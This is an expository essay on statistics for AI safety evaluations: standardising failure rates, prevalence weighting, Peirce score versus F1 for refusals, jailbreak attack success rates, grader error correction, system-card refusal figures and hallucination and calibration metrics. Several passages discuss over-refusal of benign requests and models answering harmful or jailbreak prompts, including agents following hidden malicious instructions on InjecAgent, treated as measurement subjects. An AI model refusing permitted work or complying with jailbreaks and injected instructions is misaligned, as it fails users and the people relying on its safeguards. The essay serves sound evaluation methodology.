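Skill scores and AUROC apply to monitors and other forecasters. Most safety tests report only failure rates, and two such tests may contain the same categories of request in different proportions. Demographers had a similar problem in the 1840s. Edwin Chadwick compared the health of districts by the average age at death, and F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages. According to Keiding and Clayton, Neison apparently worked out the remedy over Christmas 1843. It is now called direct standardisation:

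standardised rate = Σ (category's share of the standard mix) × (failure rate in that category)

Suppose that two developers use tests made up of jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests:

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks as a share of its test | 80% | 20% |
| Failure rate on jailbreaks | 20% | 30% |
| Failure rate on plain requests | 2% | 3% |
| Raw failure rate | 16.4% | 8.4% |
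| Rate standardised to half jailbreaks, half plain | 11.0% | 16.5% |

N looks safer only because its test has fewer jailbreaks. M has the lower failure rate in both categories, so it would also have the lower overall rate with any common mix. If each model were better in one category, the standard mix could determine which had the lower overall rate, so evaluators should choose the mix before they see the results. *A General formulation for standardization of rates* (2008) makes the stronger criticism that the age standardisation used in US cancer statistics can introduce a distortion where there was none.

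The method assumes that failure rates within each category carry over. N's 30% must also be the rate at which it would fail on the jailbreaks in M's test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) writes this assumption as a formula for deployment:

Q(category, result) = Q(category) × P(result | category)

P describes the test and Q describes deployment. The mix of categories can differ between the two, but the results within each category must follow the same distribution. The test must also cover every category that occurs in deployment, because reweighting can't supply results for a category with no test items.

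Broad categories can easily violate the assumption. Keiding and Clayton retell an example published in 1882 by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who compared 341 deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected at the general population's death rates. National rates for each age predicted 301 deaths, so the doctors' mortality seemed unusually high. Separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts predicted 392, which made the doctors seem healthier than average. Westergaard advised subdividing the data until the result stopped changing. A safety test with 100 prompts per category would have far too few to subdivide that far.

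Westergaard's calculation is an example of indirect standardisation, which is useful when a developer publishes only the total number of failures. An evaluator multiplies the number of test items in each category by a reference model's failure rate for that category, adds the results to get an expected number of failures, and divides the actual number by it. Because each ratio is weighted by its own test's mix of categories, ratios from different tests are not strictly comparable, a fault of the method that the statistician Udny Yule pointed out in 1934.

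### Weighting failures by prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose using real traffic as the standard mix. For each category of request, they calculate

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. Two rows of their summary table are wrong:

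| Category | Prevalence | Printed refusal rate | Printed result | Formula with printed rate | Correct refusal rate | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.978 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.951 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.848 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.806 | 0.0115 |

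The printed result for violence can't be right, because it is larger than the prevalence, which would mean Haiku answered more violent requests than users made. Applying the formula to the printed refusal rates gives 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, which reverses their printed order.

But the printed refusal rates are also wrong. A table of 20 models in the paper's appendix gives Haiku a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. The summary table swaps the refusal rates and results for these two categories. With the correct rates, sexual content comes out nearly ten times as frequent as violence. The error doesn't affect Yu and colleagues' main argument that similar refusal rates can hide large differences in how often users see harmful content.

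Their statement that the adjustment preserves model rankings holds only within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. Adding up the categories can change the order, as two other models in the appendix show:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, plain average of the four categories | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Refusal rate for sexual content | 68.8% | 80.2% |
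| Requests answered, per 100,000 messages | 2,000 | 1,370 |

Opus refuses more on average, but Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which make up 86% of the weight. (The totals assume that no message belongs to two categories.)

Re-weighting matters less when the same models do well in every category. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) re-weighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, in three ways. Llama 3 70B, the leading model of the 15, scored 79.7% with subjects weighted equally, 79.6% with questions weighted equally and 77.6% with extra weight on science and mathematics. The ranking didn't change.

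### What the prevalence formula omits

The formula counts an erotic story and instructions for an attack as one failure each. On the corrected figures, violence would be a bigger problem for Haiku than sexual content if an average violent response did more than about ten times as much harm as an average sexual one. For self-harm to be the bigger problem, an average response would have to do about 1,000 times as much harm as an average sexual one.

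Yu and colleagues recognise this and suggest multiplying by severity as well. For example, they estimate the annual copyright liability of a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% prevalence of jailbreaks, a 0.2% chance of litigation, 3.65 million queries a year and damages of $31,591 to get roughly $10,000. They present this figure only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

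Even so, the severity figure is probably much too low. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise a lot. Yu and colleagues put awards two standard deviations from the middle at $345 and $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the liability is more than ten times higher. The same problem would affect any category in which a few rare failures cause most of the harm.

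The prevalence data are also weak. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the *WildChat* conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free, anonymous access to ChatGPT. They warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. A small number of users can also have a large effect on the figures. One jailbreak prompt for erotica appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

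Two automated classifiers flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of WildChat's user messages as toxic, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. OpenAI's classifier gave a rate of 6.05% for WildChat but 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, and *ShareChat* (2025) found 2.9% in conversations that users had chosen to share. Halving a category's prevalence halves its calibrated frequency, so the choice of collection can matter as much as a large difference between models.

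The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. Many messages that a classifier flags as sexual may be milder than the benchmark's prompts, and answering some of them may be acceptable.

OpenAI's production figures for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allow a rough check. In those figures, sexual content is about five to eight times as common as violence, which is close to the ratio for Haiku. But they show only 53 to 110 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 turns, whereas the formula gives 1,150 for Haiku. The models, users and definitions all differ, so this gap doesn't show that the formula was wrong about Haiku. Still, the formula's results are more credible as a ranking of categories than as a count of incidents.

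Small samples can also hide failures. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so the formula gives a frequency of zero. The published self-harm rates are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test of only about 90 prompts. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 90 about 40% of the time. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that bringing this chance below 5% would take 299 prompts. A prevalence-weighted table therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate for each category, especially those with no observed failures.

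Yu and colleagues also multiply by the number of users. In their test of conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the teenage users and Claude 3%. A health agency deciding which company to contact first could use that figure, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should look at the failure rates and how serious the failures were.

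## Refusal and harm-detection scores

Prevalence weighting counts only the harmful requests that a model answers, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect result. A fairer score also counts the benign requests that the model refuses. The Brier score can't do this because it needs a stated probability, and a refusal is a yes-or-no act. Sending the same request 100 times and counting the refusals measures how consistently the model refuses, not the probability that the request is harmful.

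Evaluators can instead treat a refusal as a yes-or-no forecast that the request is harmful, like one of Finley's tornado warnings. Every request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Hit | False alarm |
| Answered | Miss | Correct negative |

The hit rate is the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, which AI developers usually call the over-refusal rate, is the share of benign requests it refuses.

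### Which measures depend on the mix

Consider a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, whatever the test. These are its scores on three tests that differ only in their share of harmful requests:

| | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Precision | 64% | 94% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
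| Peirce score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of always refusing | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| F1 of always refusing | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of refusals that concern harmful requests. F1 combines precision and the hit rate in a harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

As the share of harmful requests rises, the model's accuracy falls and its F1 score rises, even though its behaviour doesn't change. On the test with the highest share, a program that refuses every request beats the model on both measures.

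The last two measures of the model's performance use only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so they don't change with the mix:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Peirce score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in 1884 in response to Finley's figures. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two rank models identically. The Peirce score is easier to interpret because zero means no discrimination. A model that refuses at random 30% of the time has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so it scores zero. Always refusing and never refusing also score zero. This makes the Peirce score equitable, which no additive proper score for probability forecasts can be.

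A score adjusted for base rates still depends on which requests the evaluator chose. Disguised harmful requests lower the hit rate, and benign requests that sound dangerous raise the false-alarm rate.

The Peirce score also implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, one miss lowers the score as much as one false alarm. If only 1% of the requests are harmful, one miss lowers it as much as 99 false alarms. That weighting may be about right for bomb-making but far too strict for mild profanity, so evaluators should publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as the difference between them.

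The two rates also help to separate a model's ability to recognise malicious requests from its general tendency to refuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. A shift towards answering more requests of every kind would produce this pattern, even if the model's ability to recognise malice had not changed. The comparison is clear only when one model has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, because it then performs better whatever the share of malicious requests and however serious each kind of error is.

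### F1 and the R-Judge audit

R-Judge tests harm detection directly by having a language model read records of AI agents at work and judge whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score is F1. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 22 models from 2024 and 2025, 21 of which gave enough valid answers to score.

R-Judge labels 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a hit rate of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, p, so

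F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

At a base rate of p = 0.527, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 models. Its F1 would be 0.18 on a test with a base rate of 0.1 and 0.95 at a base rate of 0.9. A program that always answers "safe" would score zero on all three tests, though it is equally uninformative.

Wang and colleagues also publish balanced accuracy and the share of safe records that each model correctly cleared, for 18 of the models. The other measures follow from those two figures and the base rate:

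| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

OpenAI's o3-mini and the small Llama model have almost the same F1 score, but o3-mini rarely flags safe records as unsafe, while the Llama model flags nearly every record. F1 doesn't show this difference because its formula leaves out true negatives, the safe records correctly labeled safe.

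Turning F1 into a skill score doesn't help, because a reference forecast moves the zero of the scale but can't restore information that F1 leaves out. With the constant answer as the reference, o3-mini's skill would be (0.702 − 0.690)/(1 − 0.690) = 0.04, as if it could hardly tell safe from unsafe.

Wang and colleagues say that all five models scoring below the constant baseline can discriminate. That is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy was 0.51. With 571 records, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.55, so Haiku may have been guessing. GPT-4.1 nano is a better example of the problem because it has some ability to discriminate but still scores far below the baseline.

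The choice of measure also affects conclusions about what makes a model good at detecting harm. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly labeled safe. More knowledgeable models caught more unsafe records but were not much better at avoiding false alarms.

A detection score also doesn't show how a model will act. Llama 3.1 8B had the best result of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm's main score doesn't record refusals, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that declines. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a trade-off between AgentHarm safety and clearing safe records, with a rank correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among the 18 models. A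 quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so comparing only a handful of models can easily produce such a pattern by chance.

### Attack success rates

An attack success rate has no benign column. As on HarmBench, every request is harmful, so there is no mix to correct for.

Two attack success rates can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues define what such a rate measures by three choices: which harmful requests to include, under what conditions the attacker works, and what counts as success. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one request. A difference in any of these can give two equally robust models different scores.

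Developers often build tests from prompts that defeated an older model, which can make that model look less robust than a newer one when it isn't. If two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, independently of each other, they are equally robust. But on a test containing only the older model's failures, the older model fails every prompt and the newer one fails 10%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test with a similar bias. OpenAI instructed attacker models to get past earlier GPT models, and says that low refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against Astra having learned particular attacks, but it doesn't correct for using prompts chosen to beat its predecessors. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra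 refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests use prompts of the same kind, the gap overstates the improvement.

**Different numbers of attempts.** If each attempt has an independent probability s of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^K

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example in which each attempt has a probability s = 1% of succeeding. The attack success rate is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90.

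This formula does not reliably convert published rates to a common number of attempts when some requests are easier than others. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The single-attempt rate is still 1%, but the rate for 90 attempts is 42%, not the 60% given by the formula. An evaluator would need the success rate for each request.

The model's settings can change the success rates for individual prompts without changing their average. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the rates for individual prompts became far more varied. Two configurations can therefore look equally safe when each prompt is tried once but very different when each is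 tried many times.

In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack method could generate up to 25 responses per request and another only one. On the Vicuna model, the first led by 32 percentage points. When both were limited to five responses per request, the first trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method ran, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

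The same study compared three ways of deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrases from a list of common refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. A language model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, judged whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

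One attack method was tried with 50 requests on each of three models. Keyword matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the model grader counted 4 (2.7%). The method ranked first of eight under keyword matching and last under the model grader.

Keyword matching probably counted far too many responses as successes here. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses, 31 only restated the request. But they had no independent labels for the responses, so they couldn't measure how often each grader was wrong, and 2.7% may not be the true rate. No fixed adjustment would reconcile the graders, because for a different attack method the classifier gave a success rate of zero and the model grader gave 37.3%.

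The choice of grader and the number of attempts can also compound each other's effect on the score. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once, with no attack applied. After they sent each request 100 times, keyword matching counted a success for every request, and the model grader counted one for half. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

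**Missing responses.** Some evaluators drop outputs that they can't parse. Wang and colleagues ran InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. For the model with the lowest share, an attack success rate based on valid outputs covers only 116 of 300 items. Its rate for the whole test could fall anywhere in a range 61 percentage points wide, depending on how the other 184 are counted.

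### Correcting for grader errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The observed failure rate is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, and a model that gives 10 harmful responses in 1,000. The grader flags 9 of the 10 harmful responses and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The observed failure rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of the flags are real. With the same grader, other true rates give:

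| True failure rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 97% |

As in the AILuminate example, the grader's errors matter most when failures are rare.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is the grader's own Peirce score, here 0.88. A grader with a Peirce score of zero flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, so no correction can recover the true rate from its output.

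The correction needs a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the observed rate is 2.88% and the false-positive rate is 2%, the true failure rate is 1%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the true failure rate would be 2.1%, and with 3%, the formula would give −0.1%, which is impossible. If people checked 500 harmless responses and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2% of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would still run from roughly 1% to 3%. For a model that rarely fails, it may be better to have people check every flagged response, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

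False positives inflate attack success rates much more when evaluators make repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of its responses at random. If an attack counts as successful when at least one of 100 attempts is flagged, the measured success rate will be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Evaluators who test with many attempts therefore need to check the responses behind each success, even if the grader is accurate enough for single responses.

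The same correction for grader error may not suit every model, because graders can be stricter with some writing styles than others. A model that discusses a dangerous subject at length before declining may receive more false positives than one that declines in a sentence. The evaluator would then need to estimate error rates separately for each model.

### Refusal rates in system cards

AI developers publish their own refusal figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. (Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests for which the response did not facilitate the harm. The other columns give over-refusal, the share of benign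 requests that the model declined:

| | Harmless, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

Anthropic tested the API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). The results in the claude.ai columns are from tests with the consumer product's system prompt, which contains safety instructions.

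Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the harmless rate gives something close to a Peirce score. By this measure, Fable 5.1 comes last on the API, with 94.7 points, and first on claude.ai, with 99.2. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 has a higher harmless rate than Opus 5 but scores lower, 97.7 against 98.1, because it refuses three times as many benign requests.

The difference isn't exactly a Peirce score because the two rates measure slightly different behaviors. A response can count as harmless without being a refusal, as when a model declines the harmful part of a request and offers safe information instead.

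On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on both rates. On the API, it is 1.67 points worse on harmful requests and 0.09 points better on benign ones, so it would make fewer errors in total only if fewer than about 5% of requests were harmful. Most people would consider helping with a harmful request worse than refusing a benign one, and weighting the errors that way would lower the threshold.

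Grader errors may account for part of the 1.67-point gap. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details to reduce harm. The grading is deliberately conservative and flagged many responses that discouraged drug use. If both models actually failed on 2% of harmful requests and the grader caught 90% of those failures, false-positive rates of 3.6% for Fable 5.1 and 1.9% for Opus 5 would produce the published figures. Anthropic doesn't report the grader's error rates, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the gap is real.

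The form of the test can matter more than the choice of model. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. The five models scored between 99.90% and 100% on the single requests and between 84% and 89% on the longer conversations, where the published margins of error were 3 to 6 points. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that the rate of safe responses in longer conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 on the API, but only from 92% to 89% on claude.ai. Anthropic warns against comparing such scores between categories, because each category has its own grading rubric.

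The over-refusal rates also don't capture everything that users experience, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they trigger, an older model answers instead. A user could therefore encounter far more unnecessary interventions than an over-refusal rate of 0.01% suggests, though some triggers are justified and a session may contain many requests.

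Scores on these test sets can't be used to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Both companies tested their models without production safeguards, but they used different prompts, policies and graders. Anthropic's harmful requests clearly violate its usage policy. OpenAI built its main safety test around cases in which its existing models weren't giving ideal responses, and the score is the share of responses that its own policies allow. The 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and the 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on cyber jailbreaks are also for different kinds of requests.

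Even comparisons between one company's cards are unreliable. OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, and Anthropic's results for older models change from card to card because it updates the tests. Within its own card, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That supports ranking those models on OpenAI's prompts, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with Claude.

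An outside evaluator could compare the two companies' models by sending them the same harmful and benign requests, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. People would also need to label a sample of each model's responses, because the grader may make more mistakes with one model's style than with the other's.

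## Honesty, hallucination and calibration scores

Declining can also be the right response to a harmless question, if the model doesn't know the answer. A test of factual honesty therefore has to score right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The ranking of models can change depending on which denominator the evaluator uses.

### AA-Omniscience and the choice of denominator

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search for answers. In the original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the prompt told models to answer only if they were confident. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model grades each response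 as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the shares of responses with those four grades, the measures are

accuracy = c

net score = 100 × (c − i)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those figures is the share of questions Fable answered wrongly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is the share of its responses that were wrong out of the 21% that were not correct, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

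Carbon's hallucination rate is low because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, not because it knows more. It gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable, but also fewer right ones. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most 66%.

Each measure answers a different question:

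| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the model give the right answer? |
| Net score | By how much do right answers outnumber wrong ones? |
| Hallucination rate | When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | How likely is it that an answer I have just received is wrong? |

The last measure is probably the one most users want, though it isn't one of the benchmark's headline figures. For Fable it is about 12/(79 + 12), or 13%.

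A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it makes no more errors. This is a base-rate problem, because the rate's denominator is the share of questions that the model fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and declines the other 48%. Its hallucination rate is 12/60, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to most of the questions it used to decline, it could get 79% right and 12% wrong, and decline 9%. Its rate would rise to 12/21, or 57%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers and many more right ones.

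The results from 2025 contain a real reversal. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues with those for Gemini 3 Pro in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The entries marked "about" and the last column follow from the published figures, with partly correct responses left out of the answers given:

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
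|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 13 | about 85% | 43% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | about 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 0 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about −6 | 26% | 58% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the worst hallucination rate of the five, but its answers were the least likely to be wrong. Haiku had by far the best hallucination rate, yet more than half of its answers were wrong because it lacked so much of the required knowledge. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the models with "higher reliability" and suggest using such models to pass questions on to a search tool. That use is sensible because it depends on detecting when the model lacks an answer. Gemini would be the better choice for someone who only reads the answers.

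A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible, and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a rare case, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. Still, a very small model can have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current list, at 8%.

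### What a wrong answer costs

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If a model assigns probability q to its answer being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is better than the zero points for declining whenever q is above one half. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k points, the model should answer only when q is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% when k is 3 and 90% when k is 9.

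The original prompt said that declining is better than being wrong, but it didn't give the confidence threshold. A cautious model that declined whenever it was less than 80% sure would follow the instruction but lose points on every question where it was between 50% and 80% sure.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which is within the possible range, it answered 1.6% of the questions incorrectly. It would then rank above Fable only if the penalty were more than about 1.8 points. A penalty of two points may be too low for a lawyer who has to find and correct every false citation.

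Artificial Analysis uses a different weighting in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and doesn't include the net score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Fable gets about 7.9 + 2.1 = 10 of the 15 available points. A model with Carbon's hallucination rate gets 4.8 points for that rate, so it would beat Fable on this part of the index with an accuracy of about 53%, despite a much lower net score. A model that declined every question would get 5 points.

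### Calibration error falls when accuracy rises

Some tests ask for a stated confidence with each answer instead of offering the choice to decline. The usual summary is calibration error, which depends on accuracy even more directly than the hallucination rate does. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer, its error depends only on how hard the test is:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
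|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The model is no better at judging its own answers in the last row than in the first.

Real models behave much like this. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, measured the accuracy and calibration error of several small models on eight sets of mathematical and factual questions. They also report AUROC, which is 0.5 if the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. These are six of the eight sets for two of the models:

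| Test | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Error | AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.4% | 0.183 | 0.72 | 39.6% | 0.436 | 0.48 |
| AMC | 62.8% | 0.338 | 0.65 | 21.9% | 0.611 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 24.1% | 0.735 | 0.56 | 36.9% | 0.451 | 0.52 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 0.789 | 0.62 | 0% | 0.853 | – |
| NQ | 9.6% | 0.873 | 0.62 | 14.7% | 0.670 | 0.52 |
| SimpleQA | 2.2% | 0.906 | 0.56 | 3.2% | 0.812 | 0.54 |

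Llama's calibration error nearly doubles between MATH500 and AIME 2025, but its stated confidence hardly changes. It got every AIME question wrong, so its error of 0.853 there equals its average confidence. On the other tests, average confidence is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, provided the model was overconfident throughout, and that sum is always between 0.81 and 0.86. Llama was about 83% confident whatever the question, and its confidence was almost no help in telling which answers were right.

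Comparing models by calibration error alone can be misleading. On TriviaQA, Llama's calibration error is much lower than Qwen's (0.451 against 0.735), but about half of that gap comes from Llama's higher accuracy and the rest from its lower average confidence. Llama's AUROC is slightly lower than Qwen's, so there is no sign that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

Improvements from training need the same check. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on each test's questions without the correct answers. Their method samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as right, and teaches the model to state a confidence equal to the share of samples that agree with its answer. On TriviaQA, this cut Llama's calibration error from 0.451 to 0.335, a fall of 11.6 points. But accuracy rose by 13.3 points, which would have reduced the error by at least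 as much if the stated confidence had not changed. The rise in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.64 is better evidence that the training helped.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known published calibration errors come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Leading models at first had low accuracy on it, and most had a calibration error above 70%. The exam uses a root-mean-square version of the error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, but for a model with constant confidence the result is still the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A model that always claims 90% confidence will therefore have an error above 70% on any test where it gets fewer than one answer in five right.

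Those errors show that the models were badly overconfident on these questions. But a later model with an error of 40% hasn't necessarily become better at recognising its mistakes, because a rise in accuracy from 10% to 50% would produce that figure even if stated confidence stayed the same.

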